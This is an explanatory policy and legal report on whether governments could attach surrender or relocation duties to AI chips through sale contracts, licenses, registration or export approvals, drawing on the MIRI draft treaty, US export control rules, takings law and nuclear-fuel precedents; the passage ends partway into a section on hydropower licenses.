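# Surrender and Relocation Duties Attached to AI Chips at Sale, Licensing or Registration

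## What is a surrender clause for AI chips, and why would anyone want one?

A surrender clause for AI chips is a term in a sale contract, license, registration or export approval that requires whoever holds the chips to hand them over or move them if a stated event occurs, such as a treaty entering into force or a president declaring an emergency. Until then, the owner runs the chips as usual. Interest in such clauses comes from proposals for international limits on AI. Under several of them, governments would quickly gather privately owned chips into monitored buildings, but the proposals contain very little about where the legal right to do that would come from.

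AI chips, also called accelerators or GPUs, are processors that developers use in large fleets to do research, train models and run the finished models for customers, according to *AI Chip Users*, a data explorer from the research group Epoch AI. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, which cost roughly $30,000 in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year, with perhaps 16 million in operation. By its count, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. Most developers of frontier models do not own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

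Governments that want to limit AI look to chips because the rest of the technology is hard to control; anyone can copy an algorithm, for example. Chips come from a very narrow supply chain. The notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, the companion to a 2025 book, list the bottlenecks: Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan has around 90% of the market for making the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines this work requires. Once installed, the chips draw so much power that large sites are hard to hide.

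### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop anyone from building AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They work on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely cause human extinction. In MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, the team acknowledges that it does not expect states to adopt this treaty without taking smaller steps first.

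Article V covers any set of AI chips, in one place or on one fast network, whose combined capacity exceeds 16 H100-equivalents. Three eight-chip servers in the same building would qualify. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares the threshold to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, so very few individuals would cross it. The threshold fits the draft's limits on training, which are set in arithmetic operations. The treaty would require approval for training runs above 10²² operations and ban those above 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach the first limit and two years to reach the second.

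Each member state would have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to locate every such cluster, register it and consolidate it into facilities declared to an international technical body. Foreign inspectors could watch the process. After that, the state would have to give the body 14 days' notice of any planned chip transfer and wait for its approval.

Little of this amounts to confiscation. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay in place and in private hands once their operators installed monitoring and tamper-proof security. Clusters below 1,000 would move to a smaller number of secure sites. For clusters in between, the outcome seems to depend on whether the operator can secure the building. Owners whose chips moved would keep title and log in remotely. If Anyone Builds It does not consider this overly onerous, since cloud customers already work that way.

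Relocation means moving the chips to a monitored facility, while the owner keeps title and may keep using them remotely. Surrender is harsher because it means giving up possession to a government or its agent, with or without ownership. The MIRI draft also contains surrender provisions. Under Article XI, the treaty's Executive Council could respond to a violation by requiring a state to relinquish AI hardware. The United States would sit on that council, which acts by consensus, so it could block such an order against itself. Under Article XV, a state that withdrew from the treaty would have to send its covered clusters abroad, into custody approved by the council, or render them permanently inoperable. A Texas company could therefore lose chips it had kept in a declared facility, in full compliance, because the United States withdrew.

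### Four months to find authority and money

Scher and colleagues write only one sentence about how the United States would do any of this at home. They say it might use eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public purposes if it pays the owner.

An official who wants to use that power needs a statute from Congress. When President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 without one, the Supreme Court ruled against him. Existing law offers no obvious substitute. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which covers rules for models rather than hardware, argues that no federal agency now has authority to impose upstream restrictions on frontier AI, and that the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense, is a contested basis for regulating it. Congress could pass a new law, but the precedent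 that Scher and colleagues cite suggests this could be slow. Congress did not enact the law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention until October 1998, about eighteen months after the United States ratified the treaty.

Whether the government owes the owner money depends on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids it to take private property for public use without just compensation. In a physical taking, the government seizes, occupies or appropriates the property, and it owes payment more or less automatically. In a regulatory taking, the owner keeps the property, but a rule restricts its use so severely that the effect is comparable. Courts usually decide whether a rule goes that far by applying the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). In that case, the city used its landmarks law to stop the owner of Grand Central Terminal from building an office tower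 on top of the station. The Supreme Court weighed the economic impact on the owner, how much the rule upset the expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action, and it found no taking.

Just compensation normally means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. It usually leaves out profits the owner hoped to earn later.

If federal agents permanently remove a university's servers, that is clearly a physical taking. A relocation order is less clear, because the owner keeps title and remote access but loses possession. The government's position looks weaker if the chips go to a federal warehouse than if the owner can choose among private data centers. Sites that stay in place raise the *Penn Central* question, because the treaty would forbid the large training runs that some owners built them for. Owners of these sites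 could also argue that the inspectors' continuing physical access means the government has occupied their property.

At $500,000 for 16 chips, or about $31,000 each, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would cost about $600 billion. The US government would owe far less than that, because newer chips deliver the same computing for less, many chips are abroad, and under the MIRI draft most would never change hands. But even 5% of $600 billion is $30 billion. The Constitution does not require payment in advance, since owners can sue for it afterwards, so the government could end up paying after years of litigation over the chips' value. It would need the legal authority before it took them.

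The 120 days look tight even leaving legal questions aside. *If Anyone Builds It* expects that states could locate the large data centers in days or weeks but might have to build more capacity before bringing in the smaller clusters. The timetable in an appendix by Scher and colleagues is looser than their own Article V. Authorities would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest covered clusters, which are the ones that have to move, would take up to two years.

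### What existing proposals contain

With a surrender clause, a government would set the duty to surrender and the price in advance, when the buyer wants something from the seller or the state. The buyer can decline the terms. A buyer who accepts them has a harder time arguing later that a surrender order upset reasonable expectations, which is a factor courts weigh under *Penn Central*. But buyers will presumably pay less for chips sold with such a clause, or look for a supplier who doesn't require one.

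No published proposal appears to contain a full surrender clause, but several include chip registration. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry in which owners record their chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator and update the entry at every sale. It rates this as highly feasible, in under a year. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) has a similar first phase, with a unique identifier for each state-of-the-art chip. A later review, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), covers a proposal under which holders would report possession, transfer and decommissioning. Such a registry would show a government whom to contact about a chip, but would not oblige anyone to give one up.

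Plan A, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, comes closer. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China agree in the scenario on joint regulation, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and relocate them to licensed data centers that both countries audit. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* adds that chip buyers and data centers would register and submit to inspection, and that buyers would need government permission to resell. A surrender duty would fit naturally into these rules, but neither account of the plan mentions one, or a price.

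If Anyone Builds It considered formal registration of every chip and every sale but left it out, reasoning that few loose chips would remain once states had cataloged the clusters. That may be right if the aim is to find chips, but it also gives up the chance to have buyers agree to terms at registration or sale. A post on the blog The Real Artificial Intelligence suggests that governments buy out chip companies and buy back stray chips, perhaps at a large mark-up. Those offers would come after the original sale, and owners could refuse them.

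### The parts of a clause

Any workable clause has to specify a trigger, a duty, a price, the persons bound and a remedy.

The trigger is the event that activates the clause. A treaty's entry into force is easy to verify, but using it as the only trigger would leave out pauses imposed by domestic law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, proposes such a pause on advanced AI development. Using an emergency declaration as the trigger would cover that case, but it would let one official decide when the duty begins, which will worry buyers.

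The duty can be to relocate the chips, surrender them, or only accept monitors on site, and a clause can include more than one of these for use if needed. The clause also needs a deadline and a minimum size.

The price might be nothing, the cost of the move, an amount set by a fixed schedule, or the market value on a given date. The date matters a great deal because a treaty banning large training runs would itself lower the chips' value. Scher and colleagues write that, under their own voluntary program, governments could buy chips outright, subsidize electricity for owners who consolidate early, or buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them in secret.

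The persons bound by a surrender clause are everyone whose cooperation the government would need. The first buyer is easy to bind, but many developers run their models on chips that someone else owns. If the clause binds only the owner, a tenant may still have a contract to use the same chips.

A surrender clause needs a remedy in case the chip holder refuses to comply. Damages are the ordinary remedy for a broken contract, but they would be nearly useless here because the government needs the chips monitored, not money. So the clause has to provide for a court order, seizure or remote shutdown. Remote shutdown depends on hardware that is not yet in place. Under Plan A, chips in licensed data centers would eventually carry software that lets either government halt them, though Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that this might not be ready in time.

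### Where a clause can attach

The government is not a party to a sale contract between a seller and a buyer, so either the contract has to name it as a beneficiary with a right to enforce the surrender clause, or the seller has to enforce the clause against its own customer on the government's behalf. Chips also often pass through server makers such as Dell or Supermicro on the way to a data center, and each sale in the chain would have to repeat the clause.

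A license or registration is directly between the government and the holder. The duty then rests on public law, and officials can enforce it without help from Nvidia. But the US has no general license to own AI chips, so Congress would first have to create the licensing scheme.

To get an export approval, the exporter applies to the Commerce Department and accepts its conditions. The foreign customer is typically covered by signed certifications instead. Such certifications were attached to sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China from January 2026, and the think tank CNAS (2026) considers them hard to verify.

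A short clause for a license or registration might read:

> 1. This clause applies if a treaty that limits clusters of AI chips enters into force for the United States, or if the President declares an AI emergency under an Act of Congress.
> 2. Within 60 days of public notice from the Secretary of Commerce, the Holder must move all Covered Chips to a monitored facility that the Secretary has approved. The Secretary may approve the building where the chips already stand. The Holder keeps title and may use the chips remotely for any lawful purpose.
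> 3. If the treaty or the declaration requires surrender, the Holder must instead deliver the chips to the Secretary, and title passes on delivery.
> 4. The United States must pay the reasonable cost of a move. For chips delivered under paragraph 3, it must pay the Holder's purchase price, less one quarter of that price for each full year since purchase.
> 5. The Holder must not sell, lease or pledge a Covered Chip to anyone who has not accepted this clause in writing.
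> 6. If the Holder misses the deadline, the Secretary may disable the chips remotely or seize them, and a federal court may order delivery.
> 7. "Covered Chips" means AI chips that the Holder acquires on or after the date of this clause, if the Holder's AI chips together exceed 16 H100-equivalents.

Some of these choices could cause problems. The payment in paragraph 4 falls to zero after four years, even if the chip still has a market price, and an owner's lawyer would challenge that first. Paragraph 5 is a promise by the Holder, so it is unclear whether it binds a buyer who never saw it. Paragraph 7 counts all the chips one holder has, whereas the MIRI draft counts chips by location and network. Counting by holder makes it harder to avoid the clause by splitting a cluster across buildings, but it would also cover a firm with two servers in each of ten offices.

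Paragraph 7 also has a limit that better drafting cannot remove. A surrender clause binds only chips acquired after the clause exists. Congress could order present owners to register and accept the same terms, but that would impose a new burden on property they already hold, without any bargain, and would fully revive the takings questions. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 are therefore outside any clause written now. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, AI chips typically last only a few years, so the share covered by the clause would grow as owners replaced them. If a treaty took effect within a year or so of the clause, most of the chips the treaty applied to could still be ones that nobody had agreed to give up.

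## What do US chip export rules already require of buyers?

The United States already attaches conditions to many foreign sales of AI chips. These conditions restrict who may use the chips and for what, and some bind the buyer long after delivery. Officials can also stop a shipment on its way or refuse the next one. But no current rule appears to require a foreign data center to give back chips it lawfully bought and installed. Export law also does not apply to a sale from Nvidia to a data center in Texas.

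### From application to revocation

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department control exports (shipments out of the United States), reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (changes in an item's use or user within one foreign country). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. These rules cover Nvidia's chips even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan, because their design and production rely on US technology.

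BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the licensing chapter of the regulations, gives the agency nine days to check an exporter's application and either decide it or refer it to other agencies, mainly the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Those agencies have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. If they disagree, the case moves up through a series of committees and can reach the president. The whole process is limited to 90 days, not counting time spent on some steps, such as a check on the recipient or a request for assurances from its government.

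BIS and applicants usually negotiate license conditions. BIS may ask the applicant to accept proposed conditions while the application is pending. If BIS has announced that it intends to refuse, it can pause the processing deadline while the applicant changes the deal and gets the foreign parties to agree. A surrender clause would therefore need no new procedure. BIS would propose it, the exporter would take it to the customer, and the customer would have to accept it to get the chips.

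A license normally lasts four years and covers only the items, uses and parties in the application. The exporter must tell the foreign recipient in writing which conditions apply to it, and BIS can require the exporter to get a written acknowledgment. According to BIS (2004), the duty to pass on conditions dates from a July 2000 regulation. The standard text in BIS's *Standard License Condition FAQs* includes a reminder of this duty. An acknowledgment would be very useful for a surrender clause because it would prove that the customer knew the terms.

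BIS may revise, suspend or revoke any license, in whole or in part, without notice. But a license is a permission to ship, so revoking it after the chips have arrived only withdraws a permission the exporter has already used. The chips remain in the data center, and running them as before is not an export, a reexport or a transfer.

BIS might be able to use its power to revise licenses to add a surrender duty after the chips have shipped, since nothing in its chapter expressly rules that out. But the buyer would have accepted different terms, so the government could not rely on the buyer's prior agreement to the duty.

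Under the same chapter, license conditions end when the item becomes eligible for export without a license or under a license exception, which is a standing permission for a category of exports. If BIS relaxed its controls on the H200 in this way in 2028 because newer chips had overtaken it, every surrender condition attached to an H200 would lapse, including those on very large clusters. To keep the duty in force, BIS would have to amend the rule or write the duty somewhere other than in the license.

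Breaching a condition has wider effects than a revocation. Once a violation involving an item has occurred, General Prohibition Ten of the regulations bars anyone who knows of it from using, storing, servicing, financing or reselling the item. If a buyer defied a surrender condition, the server maker could no longer legally repair the machines, and cloud customers who knew of the breach would risk penalties. This would put pressure on the buyer but would not itself give the government the chips.

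### What BIS now demands for AI chips

On January 15, 2026, BIS began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also covers AMD's MI325X and weaker chips. To qualify, an exporter must make many certifications, some of which protect American customers. For example, it must certify that the exports will not delay US orders and that, for each chip model, the total computing power sent to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received. An independent US-based laboratory must also test samples from every shipment in the United States to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims.

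Other certifications concern what happens in China after delivery. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military use and that no military or blacklisted party will get remote access to them. It must also describe the building's physical security and the customer's procedures for screening users, and list any intended cloud users from eight places, including China and Russia. If the customer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the customer will not pass on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees.

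BIS already requires promises about a Chinese buyer's conduct for as long as the chips are running. Most of these promises come from the exporter, and none is a promise to return the chips. If a promise was false when the exporter made it, the license is treated as void from the day BIS issued it. The exporter then faces penalties for shipping without a license, but the chips remain in China.

Under a different program, BIS deals directly with the foreign operator. Since October 2024, data centers have been able to apply for validated end user status, which lets them receive AI chips without a separate license for each sale. In return, the operator submits its security arrangements and customer list for review, keeps records, reports to BIS and agrees in advance to visits by US officials. In January 2025, BIS updated the terms as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme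 that the Biden administration issued in its last days. BIS never enforced that scheme and formally rescinded it in November 2026, so the 2024 terms presumably apply. They would be a natural place for a surrender clause, because the operator makes its own commitments to the US government, wants something valuable in return and has already agreed to inspections.

The newest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS's announcement (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around export rules by renting computing from data centers in third countries. An exporter now needs a license to send AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will provide a significant volume of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries.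 The rule does not count computing for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Exporters also now need a license to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil because of the risk of diversion, unless the recipient belongs to a US company and the exporter reports the sale.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This BIS measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. One H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s, nearly fifty times the 16-chip threshold in the MIRI draft treaty. BIS adds up the computing across data centers that operate as a linked whole, so an operator cannot get below the threshold just by splitting a customer's work between two buildings.

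The rule comes closest to a surrender clause where it puts a new duty on people who own chips already installed abroad. If a data center starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after receiving its chips, its owner or operator must get a license, even if that owner had no part in the original export. BIS can require this because a change of use is an in-country transfer. Data centers that were already serving such customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. This deadline is shorter than the 120 days in the MIRI draft.

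The penalty for missing that deadline is much weaker than surrender. Data centers that continue without a license will "face future export restrictions", so they may be unable to buy more chips, though they keep the ones they have. That is a serious threat to an operator who plans to expand, but it would matter little to one who expected a treaty to end chip sales anyway. The rule could still change, since BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of past deployments contestable.

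### Goods that have to come back

Export law contains some duties to bring goods back. Under BIS's *Return or unloading of cargo*, enforcement officials can order a carrier to return a shipment to the United States, unload it for inspection, or leave it at a port under bond, so that it cannot enter any country's commerce without BIS's approval. "Carrier" covers anyone in charge of the ship, aircraft or truck, in the United States or abroad. Officials need no court order and only have to give a copy of their order to one such person. But this power applies to the carrier and the cargo, so it ends at delivery.

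The other duty is to return goods exported temporarily. BIS's *Temporary imports, exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) (TMP)* lets exporters send certain items abroad for temporary use without applying for a license. The goods must come back as soon as practicable and, with some exceptions, within one year, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). Exporters cannot use this exception to make a sale, because it is unavailable if they have received an order to buy the item before shipping it, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary imports, exports, reexports, and transfers*.

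BIS can also issue individual licenses for temporary exports. An exporter with such a license who decides to leave the goods abroad must apply again, with the same documents as for a new export to that destination. The chips therefore have to come back unless BIS approves their staying, whereas chips exported under an ordinary license can remain abroad if nobody finds a legal reason to remove them. BIS could in principle approve large clusters this way, perhaps for three years at a time, with the exporter leasing the machines instead of selling them. But this arrangement would be worth much less to the customer than a purchase, and lenders would probably be wary of it.

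Recent practice points away from recalling chips that buyers have bought outright and installed. On May 31, 2026, BIS published guidance about AI chips for companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another embargoed country, wherever the chips were going. These chips had needed a license since 2023. BIS explained that they still did, although it had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had restated the requirement. Some data centers might therefore have been holding chips that arrived without a necessary license. BIS (2026) nevertheless told "bona fide operators" that they did not have to stop using them. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* reads this as covering chips that may have lacked a valid license.

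The permission lasts only "until further notice", and the guidance does not define a bona fide operator, as Holland & Knight (2026) point out. BIS could presumably withdraw the permission and tell operators to switch the chips off, but that order would not require them to deliver the chips.

In a similar earlier case, BIS announced in August 2025 that it would end the validated end-user status that Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean chipmakers, had used to bring US manufacturing equipment into their Chinese factories. The equipment stayed in the factories. BIS planned to license what they needed to keep running, but not to let them expand or upgrade.

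### Could BIS impose a surrender condition now?

The argument that the Commerce Department could require chips to be returned under a future AI treaty starts with the text of ECRA, which lets the department attach conditions to licenses, for foreign persons as well as Americans. The department can also take any other action necessary to carry out the act, unless other law prohibits it, as BIS noted when it issued the January rule. The act's statement of policy includes restricting exports to fulfill the country's declared international obligations, which would include a treaty on AI. Requiring chips to be returned if such a treaty takes effect can fairly be described as a limit on the terms of the export, and BIS already imposes a similar condition whenever it licenses a temporary export.

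BIS would have procedural advantages too. ECRA exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and take comments first, and from most of the ordinary grounds for court review. When a Chinese textile company challenged its place on an export blacklist in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against it, because such a challenger must show that the Commerce Department clearly exceeded its powers. An exporter might meet that standard, but it would have to sue the agency whose licenses it depends on.

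The opposing argument is that ECRA is about goods moving to and between foreign users. In a temporary export, both parties know the return date from the start. A surrender condition would end a permanent sale, perhaps years later, because of an event the buyer did not cause, and the goods might go to the government. ECRA lets officials seize goods, and people convicted of violations can be made to forfeit them, but those powers are for enforcing the controls. Nothing in the act looks like a power to acquire property from someone who has complied with every rule. The act also provides no fund to pay such a person, and agencies cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated.

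Courts have lately been skeptical of agencies and presidents who claim very large powers under broadly worded statutes. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that an emergency statute allowing the president to "regulate" imports did not allow him to impose tariffs. A company fighting a surrender order would surely cite the case to argue that a power to set conditions on exports does not include a power to take back AI hardware worldwide.

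BIS's authority would therefore depend heavily on the details of the condition. It would have fairly strong authority to require, in an individual license, that the customer move the chips to a monitored site or ship them back to the exporter if a defined event occurred. The customer's contract with the exporter could settle the refund, so the Treasury would not have to pay. If the monitored site was in a third country, the move would be a reexport, and the license should authorize it in advance. A condition that passed title to the United States would be much more doubtful. So would a rule that attached the duty to every chip export, because that would look less like licensing and more like a new program that Congress never voted on.

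ECRA cannot cover domestic owners, however a rule is drafted. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and a company that buys chips for a site in Virginia needs no export license. The act could cover some of these companies' foreign data centers, although the November rule exempts US companies from the new license requirement in the five diversion-risk countries. A surrender duty therefore needs a new statute for most of the chips that a treaty would cover.

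### The 15% revenue share

In 2025, a dispute arose over what the government can legally demand as a condition of an export license, though the dispute may matter little unless someone sues. That August, President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China, in connection with licenses for Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. He said he had first asked for 20%. The White House press secretary acknowledged that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected the 15% but had published no regulation requiring it.

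Critics had two main objections. ECRA forbids the government to charge any fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering a license application, and the Constitution's Export Clause forbids Congress to tax exports. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exported goods because the government set it as a percentage of the cargo's value, which made it a tax rather than a payment for services. A share of sales revenue has the same flaw because it also depends on the value of the goods.

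A defender of the deal could argue that the companies volunteered the money, but this is weak because they were offering it to the agency that decided whether they could sell at all. A defender could also argue that a share of later revenue is not a fee for handling an application. The wording gives that argument some support, but the ban on such fees would achieve very little if officials could avoid it by collecting the money after the sale. No court settled the matter, and the two companies best placed to sue were the ones that wanted the licenses.

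The government then found a more secure legal basis for charging. In January 2026 it imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips under a trade law that allows duties on imports for national security. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the tariff arrived alongside the H200 rule and uses the same performance thresholds. Because the H200 rule requires testing on US soil, chips from Taiwan have to enter the United States on their way to China, and the government can tax them as imports. Critics can still object that the tariff is a disguised export tax, but the government can at least cite a statute that authorizes it.

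A surrender condition would be easier to defend than the revenue share was, because ECRA expressly bans license fees but contains no similar ban on a duty to return goods. If the government took chips and paid nothing, or far less than they were worth, an exporter might still argue that the chips themselves were a license fee. Paying a reasonable price would mostly answer that objection, though BIS would need Congress to provide the money. A separate question is whether the Constitution gives anyone a right to export, which would limit what the government can demand in return for permission.

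### The bills before Congress

The AI OVERWATCH Act, one of two bills pending in December 2026 that would change the chip rules, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can for major arms sales. Because the bill deals with exports, it would not affect chips already abroad.

The Chip Security Act is more useful for a surrender clause. Under the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have a year to require that exported AI chips carry a "chip security mechanism", a way to check whether someone has diverted them to a forbidden destination. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the bill and complains that a year is too slow. The department could choose software, hardware or physical security. One option is periodic inspection at the customer's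 site. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first. The same weakness would affect a surrender clause, because a government has to know where the chips are on the day it calls for them. But the provision covers only chips that go to or move within foreign countries, and it aims to detect smuggling, not to recover chips from lawful owners.

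Both bills may pass as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always enacts. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three China-focused chip measures to it, which Beijing condemned (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a slate of chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report relayed by Political Wire (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Negotiators were still working on the final text in early December, and neither bill had become law.

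## Which regulated industries already hold property that the government may take back?

Private companies and laboratories already hold reactor fuel, hydroelectric dams, merchant ships, airliners and dangerous pathogens on terms that let the government demand them. Congress could copy from these statutes if it wrote a surrender duty for chips inside the United States. The statutes differ much more in what the government must pay than in its power to take the property. The government usually owes full value for things the owner bought on the open market. It has paid less mainly where it had contributed something itself, such as the use of a river or a construction subsidy.

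### Nuclear material

Nobody in the United States may own or hold special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium, which can fuel reactors or bombs) without a license. Under *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, every license is subject to the government's reserved right to recapture the material, and the holder has only the rights to the material that the license defines. The license is also subject to all other provisions of atomic energy law "now or hereafter in effect", so provisions that Congress adds later apply to existing license holders.

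If Congress declares a war or national emergency, the U.S. Code lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) order the recapture of special nuclear material when it finds this necessary for the common defense and security. The NRC may also suspend licenses, enter plants and order them to operate. The power was still in the NRC's regulations in June 2026, according to eCFR's *Suspension and operation in war or national emergency*. But Congress has probably never made such a declaration since creating the power in 1954, when the Atomic Energy Commission handled licensing. It last declared war in 1942, and presidents declared the national emergencies since then.

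If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) revokes a license, the U.S. Code lets it immediately retake all the special nuclear material the licensee holds, without any declaration by Congress. Grounds for revocation include a false statement in the application, failure to run the facility as the license requires, and any breach of the NRC's rules. In cases of "extreme importance" to national defense or public safety, the NRC may recapture the material first and follow the usual administrative procedures afterwards. The NRC's regulation for reactors, *Retaking possession of special nuclear material*, likewise allows retaking when a license is revoked. A separate regulation for holders of nuclear material extends this to licenses that are only suspended or modified, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal rules.

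The broadest power applies to nuclear material. The U.S. Code authorizes the government to "take, requisition, condemn, or otherwise acquire" any special nuclear material, to the extent it considers this necessary to carry out atomic energy law. A similar power covers source material, mainly natural uranium and thorium. The government could therefore take fuel from a utility that has followed every rule, even when there is no war or other emergency.

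What the government owes depends on which of these powers it uses. For a peacetime requisition, it must pay just compensation for the material. For recapture in a war or emergency, the section requires payment only for "damages caused by" the recapture, which might not include the price of the fuel. But the compensation chapter of the U.S. Code lists that section among those under which the United States must pay for any property it takes, so the owner can probably claim the fuel's value too. The list does not include recapture after revocation or in cases of extreme importance. For those, the law requires just compensation only for the government's use of the facility.

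This gap is probably left over from the period before 1964, when the government owned all special nuclear material and so had nothing to pay for when it took the material back. When Congress allowed private ownership, it added the new requisition power to the compensation list but left out revocation. A utility that lost its fuel through revocation could argue that it still holds title, since the section covers only possession, or it could sue under the Fifth Amendment. The NRC could reply that a company forfeits the material when it breaks the terms of its license, but that reply would not work in a case of extreme importance where the licensee had done nothing wrong. A chip statute could avoid the problem by setting the payment for each trigger separately.

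The payment procedure would suit chips because owners would get some money without waiting for a court. The agency decides what the property is worth, and an owner who disagrees receives 75% of that amount and can sue for the rest. If the agency valued a cluster at $10 million and the owner thought it was worth $14 million, the owner would get $7.5 million and could sue for the other $6.5 million.

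### How reactor fuel became private property

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (U.S. Congress, 1954) made all special nuclear material in the country the property of the United States. Companies could hold it under license, usually for a fee, but every license had to state that the government kept title, so recapture at that time meant the government taking back property it already owned.

Even under that regime, if the AEC decided that a new substance counted as special nuclear material, the government took title to it and paid just compensation to anyone who owned an interest in it at that moment. A company that owns AI chips today would be in roughly the same position if a new law covered them.

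By the early 1960s, utilities were ordering large commercial reactors, and in March 1963 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked Congress to end mandatory government ownership of nuclear materials. Industry supported the bill, and President Johnson signed it in August 1964. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, Johnson (1964) said that the ownership requirement was no longer appropriate for a growing civilian industry, but that the government would keep the control it needed. Money was also a reason, since the AEC (1965) estimated that the government might otherwise have had three or four billion dollars tied up in reactor fuel by 1980. The AEC expected private ownership to raise the cost of nuclear power slightly, by 0.02 to 0.04 cents per kilowatt-hour at most reactors, until competition offset the increase in the 1970s.

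Private ownership became legal at once, but the full change took nine years. After 1970, the AEC could supply new fuel to power companies only by selling it or by enriching uranium they already owned. By June 30, 1973, the companies had to buy the fuel they were leasing or return it. The AEC could agree to buy back unused material at no more than its own current selling price. Until the end of 1970, it had to guarantee a purchase price for plutonium that domestic reactors made from fuel it had supplied.

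In the same act, the U.S. Congress (1964) gave the AEC the power to requisition privately owned material in return for just compensation. The act also revised the purpose of atomic energy law so that government control applied to special nuclear material "whether owned by the Government or others". One stated aim was to ensure that the government could make and enforce agreements with other nations on controlling this material. A treaty's entry into force would not by itself trigger the requisition power, but the power would probably cover privately held plutonium that a treaty required the United States to collect. This is the closest thing in existing law to a surrender clause for an arms control agreement.

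Neither the AEC nor the NRC seems to have seized a commercial power plant's fuel, but the government has failed to collect spent fuel that it agreed to take. Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, a reactor operator must have a contract with the Energy Department to get or renew a license. The operators paid a fee, and the department agreed to start taking the fuel and title to it by January 31, 1998. It has never started because it had nowhere to put the fuel. Courts have since made the government pay more than $10 billion in damages. Unlike a working chip, spent fuel is a burden to its owner, but a chip statute could fail in the same way if no monitored facility was ready when the trigger occurred.

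### Hydropower dams

A company that wants to build a dam on a navigable river usually needs a license from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Original licenses usually run for 50 years, according to the eCFR. When a license expires, the United States may take over the project under Title 16 of the U.S. Code. It must give at least two years' written notice and pay the licensee before taking possession.

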